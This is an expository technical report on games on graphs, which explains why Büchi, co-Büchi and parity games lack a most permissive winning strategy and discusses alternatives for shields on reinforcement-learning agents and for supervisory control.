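# Why Büchi and parity games have no most permissive winning strategy, and what can be used instead

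## Games on graphs, winning conditions and shields

A game on a graph models a system that must meet a specification whatever its environment does. Two players move a token along the edges of a finite directed graph forever, and the token's path determines the winner. Computer scientists use these games to build controllers that are correct by construction. One player represents the controller and the other represents its environment, so a winning strategy for the controller is a program that meets its specification however the environment behaves. The same games are also used to build *shields*, components that run alongside a learning agent and prevent it from taking actions that would violate a specification.

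A shield should restrict the agent as little as possible, so its designer looks for a winning strategy that allows as much as possible. If the specification only forbids something bad, one winning strategy allows everything that any winning strategy allows. Specifications that also require progress, such as returning to a charging station again and again, generally have no such strategy, so designers need an alternative.

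### The game

The game is played on a graph with finitely many states, joined by directed edges. Each state belongs to one of two players, the *agent* or the *environment*. Papers also call them Eve and Adam, Player 0 and Player 1, or system and environment, but *agent* and *environment* suit robots and learning programs best. A token marks the current state, and the player who owns that state moves the token along an outgoing edge. Every state has at least one outgoing edge, so the game goes on forever. The resulting infinite path is a *play*, and a finite beginning of a play is a *history*. Some papers give the agent actions instead of edges and let the environment pick among the possible results of an action. This is equivalent, because each action can be represented by an edge to an extra environment state, from which the environment picks the result.

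A *strategy* for the agent fixes its next move after every history that ends in one of its own states. The strategy wins from a given state if every play that starts there and follows it meets the objective. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent has a winning strategy. From every other state, the environment has a strategy that prevents the objective from being met, whatever the agent does. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) derives this from a general theorem called Borel determinacy. This does not hold for every game. In rock-paper-scissors, where both players move at once, neither has a winning strategy.

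A strategy may depend on the whole history, which makes it an infinite object. A *memoryless* strategy looks only at the current state. A *finite-memory* strategy uses a small automaton to update a memory value after each move, and chooses the next move based on that value and the current state. A rule like "at most five visits to the kitchen" needs such a memory to count the visits. The games considered here can be won without memory. Even in a parity game, the most general kind discussed below, whichever player wins from a state can do so with a memoryless strategy. Memory becomes useful when the agent wants some freedom in choosing its moves as well as a win.

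### Winning conditions

Five objectives matter, and each has a counterpart among the errands one might give a robot.

- **Safety:** the play never enters a set of bad states. The robot must never drive down the stairs.
- **Reachability:** the play visits a goal set at least once. The robot must deliver this parcel.
- **Büchi:** the play visits a goal set infinitely often. The robot must keep coming back to its charger.
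- **Co-Büchi:** the play visits a bad set only finitely often. The robot may cross the laboratory a few times, but must eventually stay out of it for good.
- **Parity:** each state carries a number, its *priority*, and the highest priority that the play visits infinitely often must be even. The robot must keep coming back to its charger (priority 2) and enter the laboratory (priority 3) only finitely often, while all other places have priority 1.

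Büchi and co-Büchi objectives are special cases of parity objectives. A Büchi objective uses priorities 1 and 2, with 2 assigned to the goal states, and a co-Büchi objective uses 2 and 3, with 3 assigned to the bad states. Priorities that occur only finitely often do not count, however high they are. Bertrand and colleagues illustrate this with a play whose priorities run 1, 2, 4, 7, 5, 7, 5 and then alternate between 3 and 6 forever. This play is winning because 6 is the highest priority that recurs forever, and the two early 7s do not matter. A play that ends by repeating 3 forever is losing.

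Papers differ on whether the highest or the lowest recurring priority decides the winner. *Permissive strategies*, by Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, uses the lowest, while the rest of this report uses the highest. The two conventions are mathematically equivalent, since replacing each priority *p* by 2*d* − *p*, where *d* is the largest priority, reverses the order and preserves parity. But the convention matters when reading a diagram, because a play that alternates between priorities 1 and 2 wins if the highest decides and loses if the lowest does.

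A play violates a safety objective at a definite moment, when the token enters a bad state and the agent loses. Büchi, co-Büchi and parity objectives have no such moment, because adding or removing a finite beginning never changes whether a play satisfies them. For example, a robot has not violated "charge infinitely often" after a thousand steps without charging, nor has it fulfilled the objective after charging a thousand times. Any device that watches the robot at runtime sees only finite histories like these.

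The winning region depends on the objective as much as on the graph. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023), a paper about compact descriptions of many winning strategies at once, illustrates this with a small graph whose states are *a* to *f*. If the agent must never see *f*, it wins only from *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and it must never take the edge from *d* to *e*, because from *e* it can no longer be sure of avoiding *f*. If the agent must instead visit *c* or *d* infinitely often, it wins from every state, and no single edge is forbidden. It may go from *a* to *b* any number of times, provided that it also keeps going from *a* to *c* or *d*.

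### Allowing more than one move

An ordinary strategy allows only one move at a time, which is usually more restrictive than the specification requires. A *multi-strategy* gives a non-empty set of allowed moves after each history that ends in an agent state. It is winning if every infinite play that uses only allowed moves meets the objective. The agent then wins however it chooses among the allowed moves, whether greedily or at random.

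Bernet and colleagues compare multi-strategies by the plays they allow. One is *more permissive* than another if it allows all the plays that the other allows and more. They wanted more plays for two practical reasons. If a controller temporarily cannot make one of its moves, it may be able to make another instead of waiting for the fault to clear. An engineer who later refines the controller also has more behaviour to choose from, whereas a less permissive strategy might already have excluded the refinement.

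This ordering leaves many pairs incomparable, since two multi-strategies may each allow plays that the other forbids. The "best" winning multi-strategy can therefore mean the *largest*, which allows every play that any winning multi-strategy allows, or a *maximal* one, meaning that no winning multi-strategy is strictly more permissive. A collection of multi-strategies can have several maximal members and no largest one. An infinite collection may lack even a maximal member, because for every member there may be another that is strictly more permissive. Papers on shields tend not to distinguish the two terms clearly. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) calls a winning strategy "maximally permissive" if it subsumes every winning strategy, which makes it the largest.

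### Shields for learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives an observation and a reward from the environment, and over many rounds learns a *policy*, a rule for acting, that earns a high expected reward. During training, it has to balance exploiting the best action it knows with exploring others to gather information (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Exploration can cause accidents. A trained policy can cause them too, since a high average reward does not rule out an occasional disaster.

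The usual model of the agent's environment is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a finite set of states, one of them initial, a finite set of actions, a probability distribution over next states for each state and action, and a reward for each transition. An MDP can be seen as a game in which the environment moves at random. The agent maximises its expected return, commonly the discounted sum *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where a discount factor *γ* below 1 gives later rewards less weight.

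In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues add a shield to this loop, using an idea that Bloem and others proposed in 2015 for reactive systems in general. They start from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. The model needs no probabilities, but it must cover everything the real environment might do. Together, the specification and model define a safety game, and a standard algorithm computes its winning region. The shield permits exactly those actions that keep the game inside the winning region whatever the environment does next.

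One of their examples is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. At most one litre per second flows out, between one and two flow in while the valve is open, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The game for this specification has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is still safe, but a valve opened then would have to stay open for three seconds, and an inflow of two litres per second with no outflow would bring the tank to its limit.

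A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the action the agent has chosen and replace it if it is unsafe. The second kind works even with a finished policy that has no information about the shield. If the policy is still learning, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from an action that it chose but never carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the rejected action or giving it the reward that its replacement earned. With both options, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

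The terms "pre-shield" and "post-shield" sometimes refer to this placement and sometimes to when the shield is applied. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2025) uses "pre-shielding" for a shield that is active while the agent trains, and "post-shielding" for one that corrects a ready-made policy at deployment. Pre-shielding lets the agent learn within the shield's limits, but the designer must recompute the shielded policy if the specification changes. With post-shielding, the designer can often replace the shield and keep the policy.

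In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing and left the learner's performance unchanged. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern. In a grid with lava, an unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In a second grid, an adversary kept catching the unshielded agent, whose reward stayed low. Shielding requires a model of which actions are dangerous and when, which Alshiekh and colleagues name as the main drawback of their method.

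A shield should block as little as possible because its designer computes it from the specification, without reference to the reward. A needlessly blocked action might be one that the best policy depends on, and the designer could not tell this from the construction. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their safety shield never blocks an action needlessly. Whenever it blocks an action, there is some MDP, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which taking that action leads to a violation with positive probability no matter what the agent does afterwards. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes the same property from the agent's side. If a policy already satisfies the safety specification, a classical shield never blocks its actions.

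Cano and colleagues state that whenever a game has a largest winning strategy, that strategy is the minimally interfering shield. Finding how little a shield can block is therefore the same problem as finding how permissive a winning strategy can be.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a minimally interfering shield, which acts only when the agent is about to do something unsafe, can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region. This is a reason to add some smoothing near the boundary, and perhaps to give up a little permissiveness there, but it hardly justifies blocking actions arbitrarily elsewhere.

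### Every play, or almost every play

So far the agent has had to win every play. Games with chance also allow a weaker standard. A policy wins *almost surely* if the play meets the objective with probability 1, so losing plays can exist as long as their total probability is zero.

For safety in a finite MDP, a policy wins almost surely exactly when it wins on every play. Any play that reaches a bad state does so after finitely many steps, and every finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability. For Büchi objectives, a policy can win almost surely without winning on every play. For example, suppose a robot tosses a fair coin every minute and drives to its charger on heads. It visits the charger infinitely often with probability 1, but an endless run of tails is also a possible play, and on that play the robot never charges.

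### A robot with two states

Most of the difficulties with progress appear in a game with just two states, *w* (work) and *c* (charger). State *w* has one edge to itself and one to *c*, and the only edge out of *c* leads back to *w*. Both states belong to the agent, so the environment makes no choices. The play starts in *w*, and the objective is to visit *c* infinitely often. In the parity version, *w* has priority 1 and *c* has priority 2.

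This example becomes an MDP if every move succeeds with certainty, each loop at *w* earns a reward of 1, and each of the other two moves earns 0. An agent that maximised only reward would loop at *w* forever and never charge.

For each whole number *k* = 0, 1, 2, … the *k-loop strategy* is the multi-strategy that allows at most *k* loops at *w* between visits to *c*, and at most *k* before the first visit. It works with a counter:

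- At *w*, if the robot has made fewer than *k* loops since the last visit to *c* (or since the start), both the loop and the edge to *c* are open to it.
- At *w*, after *k* loops, only the edge to *c* remains.
- At *c*, the counter goes back to zero and the robot returns to *w*.

With *k* = 0 the robot alternates between *w* and *c*, so the strategy needs no counter and is memoryless. With *k* = 2 the robot may work for two steps, one, or none before each trip to the charger, and may choose differently each time. The 2-loop strategy therefore allows a play that begins *w*, *w*, *w*, *c*, *w*, *c*, which the 1-loop strategy forbids because it starts with two loops in a row. A shield that enforces the *k*-loop strategy blocks the loop only after the robot has worked *k* steps without charging, and allows it again once the robot has visited the charger.

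## Why only safety games have a largest winning strategy

Every *k*-loop strategy wins, and each one allows more than the one before it, so a designer who wants the least restrictive shield for the two-state robot can keep raising *k* and never finish. Bernet and colleagues proved that in every safety game this search ends at a largest winning strategy, which contains all the others. They also proved that any other game with a largest winning strategy is in effect a safety game.

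### Safety games: stay in the winning region

To find the largest winning strategy of a safety game, start with the set *W* of all states that are not bad, and remove states from it by two rules:

- Remove an agent state if every edge out of it leads outside *W*.
- Remove an environment state if at least one edge out of it leads outside *W*.

Each removal may make another state removable, so we repeat this until neither rule applies. The remaining set *W* is the winning region. At each agent state in *W*, the largest winning strategy allows every move that stays in *W*. The proof has three steps.

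*From a removed state, the environment can force the token into a bad state.* When the rules remove an agent state, every edge from it leads to a bad or previously removed state. When they remove an environment state, at least one edge from it leads to such a state, and the environment can take that edge. Either way, the token moves to a bad state or to a state removed earlier. It can keep moving to states removed earlier only finitely many times, so it ends up in a bad state.

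*Staying in W is always possible, and it wins.* An agent state in *W* has at least one edge that stays in *W*, because the first rule would otherwise have removed it. All edges from an environment state in *W* stay in *W*. A play that starts in *W* and uses allowed moves therefore never leaves *W*, and it wins because *W* contains no bad states.

*No winning multi-strategy allows more.* Suppose a multi-strategy allows some play to leave *W*. The environment can then force a bad state whichever allowed moves the agent picks, so the multi-strategy has a losing play. A winning multi-strategy therefore keeps every play inside *W*, and so uses only moves that the stay-in-*W* strategy allows.

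This strategy is memoryless, and Anand and colleagues note that an algorithm can compute it in time proportional to the number of edges. The shield for the hot-water tank is one such strategy. Cano and colleagues derive two types of shield from this largest strategy, one that lists the safe actions in advance and one that corrects the agent's choice. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) also builds on the fact that a safety specification has a unique most permissive controller if it has any controller, and notes that liveness specifications, which demand progress, lack this feature.

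### Two states are enough to break this

In the two-state example, the *k*-loop strategy wins because the robot reaches the charger at least once in every *k* + 2 steps. The (*k* + 1)-loop strategy allows all the same plays, and also plays that begin with *k* + 1 loops.

Suppose that some multi-strategy *τ* contained all the *k*-loop strategies. When the robot has made *n* loops since the start and has not yet charged, the (*n* + 1)-loop strategy allows another loop, so *τ* must allow it too. This holds for every *n*, so *τ* allows the robot to loop at *w* forever. That play never visits *c*, so *τ* is not winning. Therefore no winning multi-strategy contains all the *k*-loop strategies, and there is no largest winning multi-strategy.

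Any winning multi-strategy for this robot must set a deadline. After each visit to the charger, it can allow only finitely many loops before it forbids the next one, since otherwise the robot could stay at *w* forever. A designer can always choose a later deadline, and the deadlines can differ between rounds. For example, a multi-strategy that allows one loop in the first round, two in the second, and so on still wins, although no *k*-loop strategy contains it. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) attaches payoffs to the same two-state graph, and there the agent can achieve the best long-run average only by delaying its visits to the goal longer and longer. No finite-memory strategy can do this, because its memory bounds the delay.

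Co-Büchi objectives have the same problem. In the same graph, let *c* now be the laboratory, which the robot may visit only finitely often. For each whole number *j*, there is a multi-strategy that allows the robot at *w* to loop or go to *c* if it has visited *c* fewer than *j* times, and only to loop otherwise. Each of these multi-strategies wins, and each allows more than the one before. A multi-strategy that contained them all would have to allow the edge to *c* after every history that ends in *w*, so it would also allow the losing play that alternates between *w* and *c* forever.

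Unlike the *k*-loop counter, the laboratory counter never resets, so the robot cannot regain a visit it has used. In both games, any finite limit is safe, but no finite limit is best.

### Any losing path inside the winning region will do

The two-state robot is a special case of a general result, which Bernet and colleagues state as Fact 8. A parity game has no largest winning strategy if its winning region contains an infinite losing path. The agent can win from every state on such a path, but it loses if it follows the path forever.

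The proof combines a finite piece of *P* with a strategy that is already known to win. Let *σ* be a strategy that wins from every state in the winning region. For each finite prefix *u* of *P*, define a new strategy *σ*ᵤ as follows:

1. As long as the play so far runs along *u*, the agent makes the next move of *u*.
2. When *u* ends, or when the environment makes a move that departs from *u*, the agent switches to *σ* and treats the current state as a fresh start.

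The switch always happens inside the winning region, because *P* never leaves that region and every edge out of an environment state in it leads to another winning state. From the switch onward, *σ* therefore produces a winning play. A parity objective depends only on what happens infinitely often, so the finite part along *u* does not affect whether the play wins, and every *σ*ᵤ is a winning strategy.

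Suppose a multi-strategy *τ* contained all the strategies *σ*ᵤ. It would allow every finite prefix of *P*, and so every move of *P*. The losing play *P* would then be one of the plays of *τ*.

For the robot with a charger, *P* is the play that loops at *w* forever, and *σ* can be the 0-loop strategy. If *u* contains *n* loops, then *σ*ᵤ makes the robot loop *n* times and then alternate between *w* and *c*. Even though each of these strategies allows only one play from *w*, no winning multi-strategy contains them all.

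If the winning region contains no losing path, the agent only has to stay inside it. The designer can then declare all states outside it bad and solve the resulting safety game, whose largest winning strategy is also the largest in the original game. In this sense, a game with a largest winning strategy is a safety game. In a parity game, the winning region contains a losing path exactly when it contains a cycle whose highest priority is odd, so the designer can test for one on the graph. In a Büchi game, this is a cycle that avoids the goal set.

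Some Büchi games do have a largest winning strategy. Suppose the robot's battery holds three steps of work, and the graph has a separate state for each remaining charge level. From the lowest level, the robot can only move to the charger. Every cycle then passes through the charger, so the robot must visit it infinitely often, and the largest winning strategy allows every move.

The environment can also turn a demand for progress into a safety requirement. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011), in *Reactive Safety*, describe a coffee machine with two requirements. When a user presses the coffee button, the machine must either signal a failure immediately or eventually brew. When a user presses the emergency button, it must stop brewing at once and for good. If the machine postpones brewing, the user may press the emergency button in the meantime and make the first requirement impossible to meet. Waiting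 therefore leaves the winning region, even though the word "eventually" suggests a Büchi-like objective. Ehlers and Finkbeiner conclude that the machine must answer every request with an immediate failure signal. By their formulas it could also brew immediately if nobody has pressed the emergency button, but it may not wait. They call such specifications *reactive safety* properties and give algorithms that detect them and convert them to ordinary safety properties.

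The conversion has to preserve the largest strategy, not just the winning region. Bernet and colleagues point out that declaring all losing states bad turns any parity game into a safety game with the same winning region. In the example of the robot with a charger, the robot can win from both *w* and *c*, so the resulting safety game has no bad states. Its largest strategy allows the robot to loop forever, which loses the original game.

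### There is not even a maximal one

When a game has no largest winning strategy, a designer can't always settle for a maximal one, meaning a winning multi-strategy that no other winning multi-strategy strictly extends. Bernet and colleagues consider only largest strategies, but a small change to their construction gives a game with no maximal winning strategy either.

Let *τ* be any winning multi-strategy, and let *P* be a losing path that starts in the initial state and stays in the winning region. Since *τ* wins, *P* cannot be one of its plays, so *τ* must forbid some move of *P*. Take the first such move. Call the history before it *h* and the state it leads to *v*. Then change *τ* in two places:

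- After *h*, allow the move to *v* in addition to everything that *τ* already allows there.
- After any history that begins with *h* and then moves to *v*, follow a strategy that wins from *v*. There is one, because *v* lies on *P* and so in the winning region.

The new multi-strategy allows every play that *τ* allows, as well as plays that begin with *h* and continue to *v*, all of which *τ* forbids. These added plays are winning because they follow a winning strategy from *v* onwards and the objective does not depend on the finite beginning. The new multi-strategy is therefore winning and strictly more permissive than *τ*. Since *τ* was arbitrary, no winning multi-strategy is maximal.

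If the robot keeps looping from the start of the play, the first move that the 2-loop strategy forbids is the third loop. The construction allows that loop once and then sends the robot to the charger. The new strategy forbids a fourth loop, so the construction applies again.

Every shield that guarantees the objective on every play therefore sometimes blocks a move that it could have allowed without losing the guarantee. A designer can always change the shield to allow any one of these moves, but the new shield will needlessly block another.

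A Büchi, co-Büchi or parity game therefore has a largest winning strategy if every infinite path from the start that stays in the winning region is winning. Otherwise, it does not even have a maximal winning strategy.

The argument relies on the objective ignoring finite prefixes, and can fail otherwise. For example, let the objective in the two-state graph be that the second state of the play is *w*. The agent can win from *w* by looping once, and it wins from *c* automatically, so both states are in the winning region. The play that starts in *w* and alternates between *w* and *c* never leaves that region, yet it loses. The game still has a largest winning strategy, which forces one loop at the start from *w* and allows every move afterwards. The losing play doesn't prevent this because its first move already makes it lose, whatever follows.

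Reachability objectives also depend on finite prefixes, since a visit to the goal counts however early it happens. But the construction needs only that adding a beginning to a winning play never makes it losing, and this holds for reachability. So a robot that must visit the charger just once has no maximal winning strategy either, because it can always delay the visit by one more step.

### Restricting the search to memoryless strategies

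A finite graph has only finitely many memoryless multi-strategies, because each one is a choice of allowed edges at each agent state. There is therefore always a maximal one among those that win, but there may be several. Bernet and colleagues give a game with two.

The robot's game has three states: a hall, a laboratory and a depot. From the hall, the robot can go to the laboratory or the depot. From the laboratory, it can only go to the depot. In the depot, it can stay put or return to the hall. The robot is the agent and owns all three states, and it may visit the laboratory only finitely many times.

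A robot that visits the laboratory again and again must keep using two edges, the one from the hall to the laboratory and the one from the depot to the hall. Forbidding either edge is enough to win, and forbidding neither loses. So there are two maximal memoryless winning strategies:

| Forbidden edge | A play from the hall that only this strategy allows |
|---|---|
| Hall to laboratory | Alternate between hall and depot forever |
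| Depot to hall | Go to the laboratory, then to the depot, and stay there |

Neither contains the other, and a memoryless multi-strategy that contained both would have to allow every edge. With memory, the agent can allow both sets of plays from the hall by keeping the edge from the depot to the hall open until the robot has visited the laboratory, and then closing it. Bernet and colleagues call a strategy *permissive* if it contains the plays of every memoryless winning strategy, which is a weaker requirement than being the largest. They add that the agent could instead close the edge after, say, five visits, which allows still more plays, and they give this as the intuitive reason why no most permissive strategy exists.

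A game can have a largest memoryless winning strategy without being a safety game. In the two-state co-Büchi game, the only memoryless winning strategy is to loop at *w*, because any memoryless strategy that allows the edge to *c* allows the robot to take it infinitely often. This makes looping at *w* the largest memoryless winning strategy, but the winning region still contains a losing path. Fact 8 therefore holds only when the comparison includes strategies with memory.

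### Finite histories cannot express "infinitely often"

Every proof above relies on the fact that a multi-strategy allows an infinite play if it allows all of the play's finite prefixes. This holds because, by definition, a multi-strategy allows or forbids one move at a time, and each move of an infinite play occurs in some finite prefix. A multi-strategy therefore cannot allow every finite number of loops and still forbid looping forever.

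In topology, a set of infinite plays is called *closed* if it contains every play whose finite prefixes all occur as prefixes of plays in the set. In *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*, Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015) define the distance between two infinite sequences as 1/*n*, where *n* − 1 is the length of their longest common prefix. Under this distance, a closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

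The plays of any multi-strategy form a closed set. So do the plays that satisfy a safety objective, because every play that violates it has a finite prefix containing a bad state. The set of plays that satisfy a Büchi objective need not be closed. For every *n*, the robot wins if it loops *n* times and then alternates between *w* and *c*. This play shares its first *n* + 1 states with the losing play that loops forever, so the distance between them is 1/(*n* + 2). As *n* grows, these winning plays converge to the losing one.

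If the agent owns every state, the game has a largest winning multi-strategy exactly when the set of winning plays is closed. Any non-empty closed set of plays from the start state is the set of plays of some multi-strategy, namely the one that allows a move whenever the resulting history is a prefix of some play in the set. The largest winning multi-strategy, if there is one, therefore corresponds to the largest closed set of winning plays. Since each single play forms a closed set, this largest set must contain every winning play, so the set of all winning plays must itself be closed. This argument needs no assumption about finite prefixes. It also explains why there is a largest winning multi-strategy for the objective that required one loop at the start, since a finite prefix determines whether a play meets that objective and its set of winning plays is therefore closed.

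With an environment, the agent can no longer pick out a single play, but taking unions causes the same difficulty. Moor (2017), in *Supervisory Control of Non-Terminating Processes*, explains it for supervisory control, a branch of control engineering in which a supervisor keeps a machine within its specification by disabling some of its events. The natural candidate for the most permissive supervised behaviour is the union of all the behaviours that supervisors can enforce, but an infinite union of closed sets need not be closed. A supervisor can still enforce the union if the specification is closed, but may not be able to otherwise.

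Moor's example is a machine that feeds workpieces from a stack with room for two. The supervisor cannot prevent the surrounding plant from taking a workpiece, but it can forbid a reload. Maintenance is possible only when the stack is empty, so the specification requires that the stack keeps becoming empty. If the supervisor always allows a reload after one workpiece is taken, the stack may never run empty. Forbidding reloads until the stack is empty solves the problem, as the 0-loop strategy does for the robot. Allowing some fixed number of early reloads also works, and so does allowing one more. The union of all these behaviours contains every sequence in which the stack keeps becoming empty, but it is not closed, and no supervisor can implement it.

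The same view explains two obstacles that Anand and colleagues list in *Follow the STARs*. They write that liveness properties do not easily lend themselves to permissive strategies, and that these properties manifest only in the infinite limit, while a shield observes a finite prefix. Both obstacles arise because the set of winning plays is not closed, so some losing plays have no finite prefix that rules out a win.

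Büchi and co-Büchi objectives are both not closed, but for different reasons. The plays with at most *j* visits to the laboratory form a closed set for each *j*, and the co-Büchi objective is the union of these sets over all *j*. The plays with at least *n* visits to the charger form an *open* set, the complement of a closed one, because a finite prefix is enough to confirm the *n*th visit. The Büchi objective is the intersection of these open sets over all *n*. The Borel hierarchy ranks sets by how many such countable unions and intersections it takes to build them, and safety objectives are at the bottom. In *Down the Borel Hierarchy*, Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann (2012) study Muller games, which include all parity games. The winner of a Muller game depends only on which states recur forever. They convert such a game into a safety game by requiring that a certain score of the opponent's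 progress never reaches 3, which yields a winning strategy for one player. They note that no conversion to a single safety game can yield winning strategies for both players, because safety objectives are lower in the hierarchy.

A designer could avoid the problem by putting a deadline into the specification. *Stability in Graphs and Games* (Brázdil, Forejt et al., 2016) considers objectives that bound the average reward within every window of a fixed length. For each one, the paper constructs a finite automaton that admits exactly the strategies that achieve the objective. In the two-state example, if *c* has a reward of 1 and *w* has a reward of 0, the designer can require an average of at least 1/(*k* + 2) over any *k* + 2 consecutive states. Each window must then contain a visit to *c*, so the robot can loop at most *k* times in a row. The *k*-loop strategy is the largest winning strategy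 for this objective.

But the designer has to choose *k*, and the specification may give no reason to prefer one value to another. Moor defends "eventually" on these grounds. If a supervisor can make the process report success eventually, it can also do so within a bounded number of steps, but the bound depends on the plant. A requirement without a number can go into a library of specifications and apply to many plants, and the synthesis algorithm then determines how quickly each can meet it.

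The other option is to change the definition of a strategy. *Compositional Synthesis and Most General Controllers* builds controllers one objective at a time, so an early controller that is too strict may remove behaviour that a later objective needs. With standard strategies, a most general controller exists only for safety objectives, so the paper introduces a different notion of strategy, under which one exists for every enforceable objective in a class that includes parity. Fact 8 also does not apply to the strategy templates of Anand and colleagues, because a template can require the agent to take an edge infinitely often, and the plays that meet such a requirement need not form a closed set.

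## First answer: keep the goal reachable and force nothing

A parity game may have no largest strategy for winning, but it always has a largest strategy for staying in the winning region. The first answer is to use that strategy as the shield. This guarantees only that the robot will always be able to keep returning to its charger, not that it will do so. The shield blocks a move only if the agent would have no winning strategy afterwards, so the agent has to make progress towards the goal itself.

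Control engineers developed an older form of this idea in the 1980s, for machinery such as robots and conveyors on a production line.

### Supervisors that only forbid

A supervisor can disable the *controllable* events of a machine, called the *plant*, but not the *uncontrollable* ones, as in Moor's example of the workpiece feeder. Engineers model the plant as a finite automaton that generates the events. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) compares supervisors to parents, who can disable options but cannot "make things happen". If several events remain enabled, the plant generates one of them, and the theory does not model how it is selected.

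Engineers *mark* the states in which the plant has completed a task. A supervisor is *non-blocking* if every sequence of events that can occur under it can continue to a marked state. This rules out deadlocks, where the plant gets stuck in an unmarked state, and livelocks, where the plant keeps moving among unmarked states and can no longer reach a marked one.

Ehlers and colleagues illustrate this with a coffee machine whose idle state is marked. When a user presses the button, the machine can grind, brew and pour in any order. The supervisor has to restrict it to two recipes, one with one grinding and two brewing steps, the other with two grinding and three brewing steps. After the first grinding step, the supervisor enables both grinding and brewing, so the machine can follow either recipe. After the second grinding step, the supervisor disables grinding. It enables pouring only when a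 recipe is complete.

This supervisor is non-blocking because the machine can still finish the cup from every point, but it may never do so. The button is uncontrollable, and pressing it during preparation has no effect, so the model includes an endless sequence in which the user keeps pressing the button and the machine never grinds.

### Why there is a largest non-blocking supervisor

If a plant has any safe non-blocking supervisor, it has a largest one. Ehlers and colleagues prove this by combining supervisors. Take any collection of non-blocking supervisors, and let a new supervisor allow an event if at least one member of the collection allows the whole history up to and including that event. The new supervisor is non-blocking for the following reasons:

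1. Every history that can occur under the new supervisor can also occur under some member of the collection.
2. Under that member, the history can continue to a marked state.
3. The new supervisor allows the same continuation.

The new supervisor is also safe if all the members are, since any unsafe history would have to occur under one of them. The argument also works for infinite collections, so combining all safe non-blocking supervisors gives the largest such supervisor.

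The construction works because non-blocking is a condition on finite histories, and each finite history comes from one member of the collection. The construction fails for "infinitely often", as the *k*-loop strategies showed. But if we mark *c* in the two-state example, the combination of all the *k*-loop strategies is a non-blocking supervisor, because the robot can always go from *w* to *c*.

A largest supervisor can exist even if supervisors can force some events. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) gives an algorithm for computing a maximally permissive supervisor in this case. The requirement is still non-blocking, so a supervisor that forces events does not necessarily guarantee recurring progress.

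### "Can always be reached" and "is always reached"

The difference between the two requirements is easy to see in temporal logic. Let *q* mean that the play is at a goal state. Ehlers and colleagues express non-blocking as AGEF *q*, which means that on all paths (A), at every point (G), some continuation (E) eventually (F) reaches *q*. The Büchi objective is AGF *q*, which means that on all paths, at every point, the path itself eventually reaches *q*. A robot satisfies the first formula if it always has a route to the charger, but it satisfies the second only if it reaches the charger again and again. Ehlers and colleagues prove that if any strategy satisfies AGEF *q*, there is a largest one, and it is memoryless. They use the same argument as for the *k*-loop strategies to show that no finite-state controller is most permissive for AGF *q*.

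To compute the largest strategy for AGEF *q*, Ehlers and colleagues declare a state bad if no path leads from it to the goal, and then solve the resulting safety game. Their proof describes only one round of this, which is not always enough. Suppose an agent state *a* has a loop and an edge to an environment state *e*, from which the environment can move either to the goal or into a dead end. The dead end is bad, so *e* is losing and the agent must not go there. The safety game still allows the loop at *a*, but without the edge to *e*, no path leads from *a* to the goal. One round would therefore leave the agent looping at *a*, so the designer has to repeat both steps on the remaining graph until nothing changes. The theorem still holds, because strategies can be combined here just as supervisors can.

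Under AGEF *q*, reaching *q* also depends on the environment's cooperation. Suppose the only road to the charger passes through a gate, and the environment decides at each step whether to open it. A path to the charger always exists, so a supervisor that lets the robot wait at the gate is non-blocking. But the environment may keep the gate shut forever, so the robot is outside the winning region of the Büchi game. Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2019), in *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes*, likewise interpret non-blocking supervision as relying on a form of cooperation from the plant.

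A shield that keeps the agent in the winning region gives a stronger guarantee, because the agent can reach the goal from there whatever the environment does. If the agent owns every state, as in the two-state example, the two guarantees are the same.

### Supervisors for infinite behaviour

Thistle and Wonham (1994), in *Supervision of infinite behavior of discrete-event systems*, extended the theory to infinite sequences of events, so that engineers could require progress itself. They proved that every specification contains a unique maximal *ω-controllable* set of sequences, which is the least upper bound of all the behaviours that supervisors can achieve. In general, no supervisor achieves this set, so it does not provide a largest strategy. Jiao, Zhang and Cai (2021), in *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior*, explain that a supervisor's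 behaviour must be both ω-controllable and closed. For the two-state robot, the maximal set contains all plays that visit *c* infinitely often, and it is not closed.

Thistle and Wonham therefore let the designer set a lower limit as well as an upper one. The designer specifies a set *E* of legal sequences and a smaller set *A* of sequences that the supervisor must allow. A suitable supervisor exists exactly when the closure of *A* lies inside the largest ω-controllable subset of *E*. For the robot, let *E* contain all plays that visit *c* infinitely often:

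- If *A* contains the plays of the 5-loop strategy, it is already closed and lies inside *E*, so a supervisor exists.
- If *A* contains, for every *n*, the play that loops *n* times and then alternates between *w* and *c*, its closure also contains the play that loops forever. That play is not in *E*, so no supervisor exists.

Schmuck and colleagues note that the designer can use the lower limit to tune how permissive the supervisor is. But the theory gives no best limit, just as it gives no best *k*.

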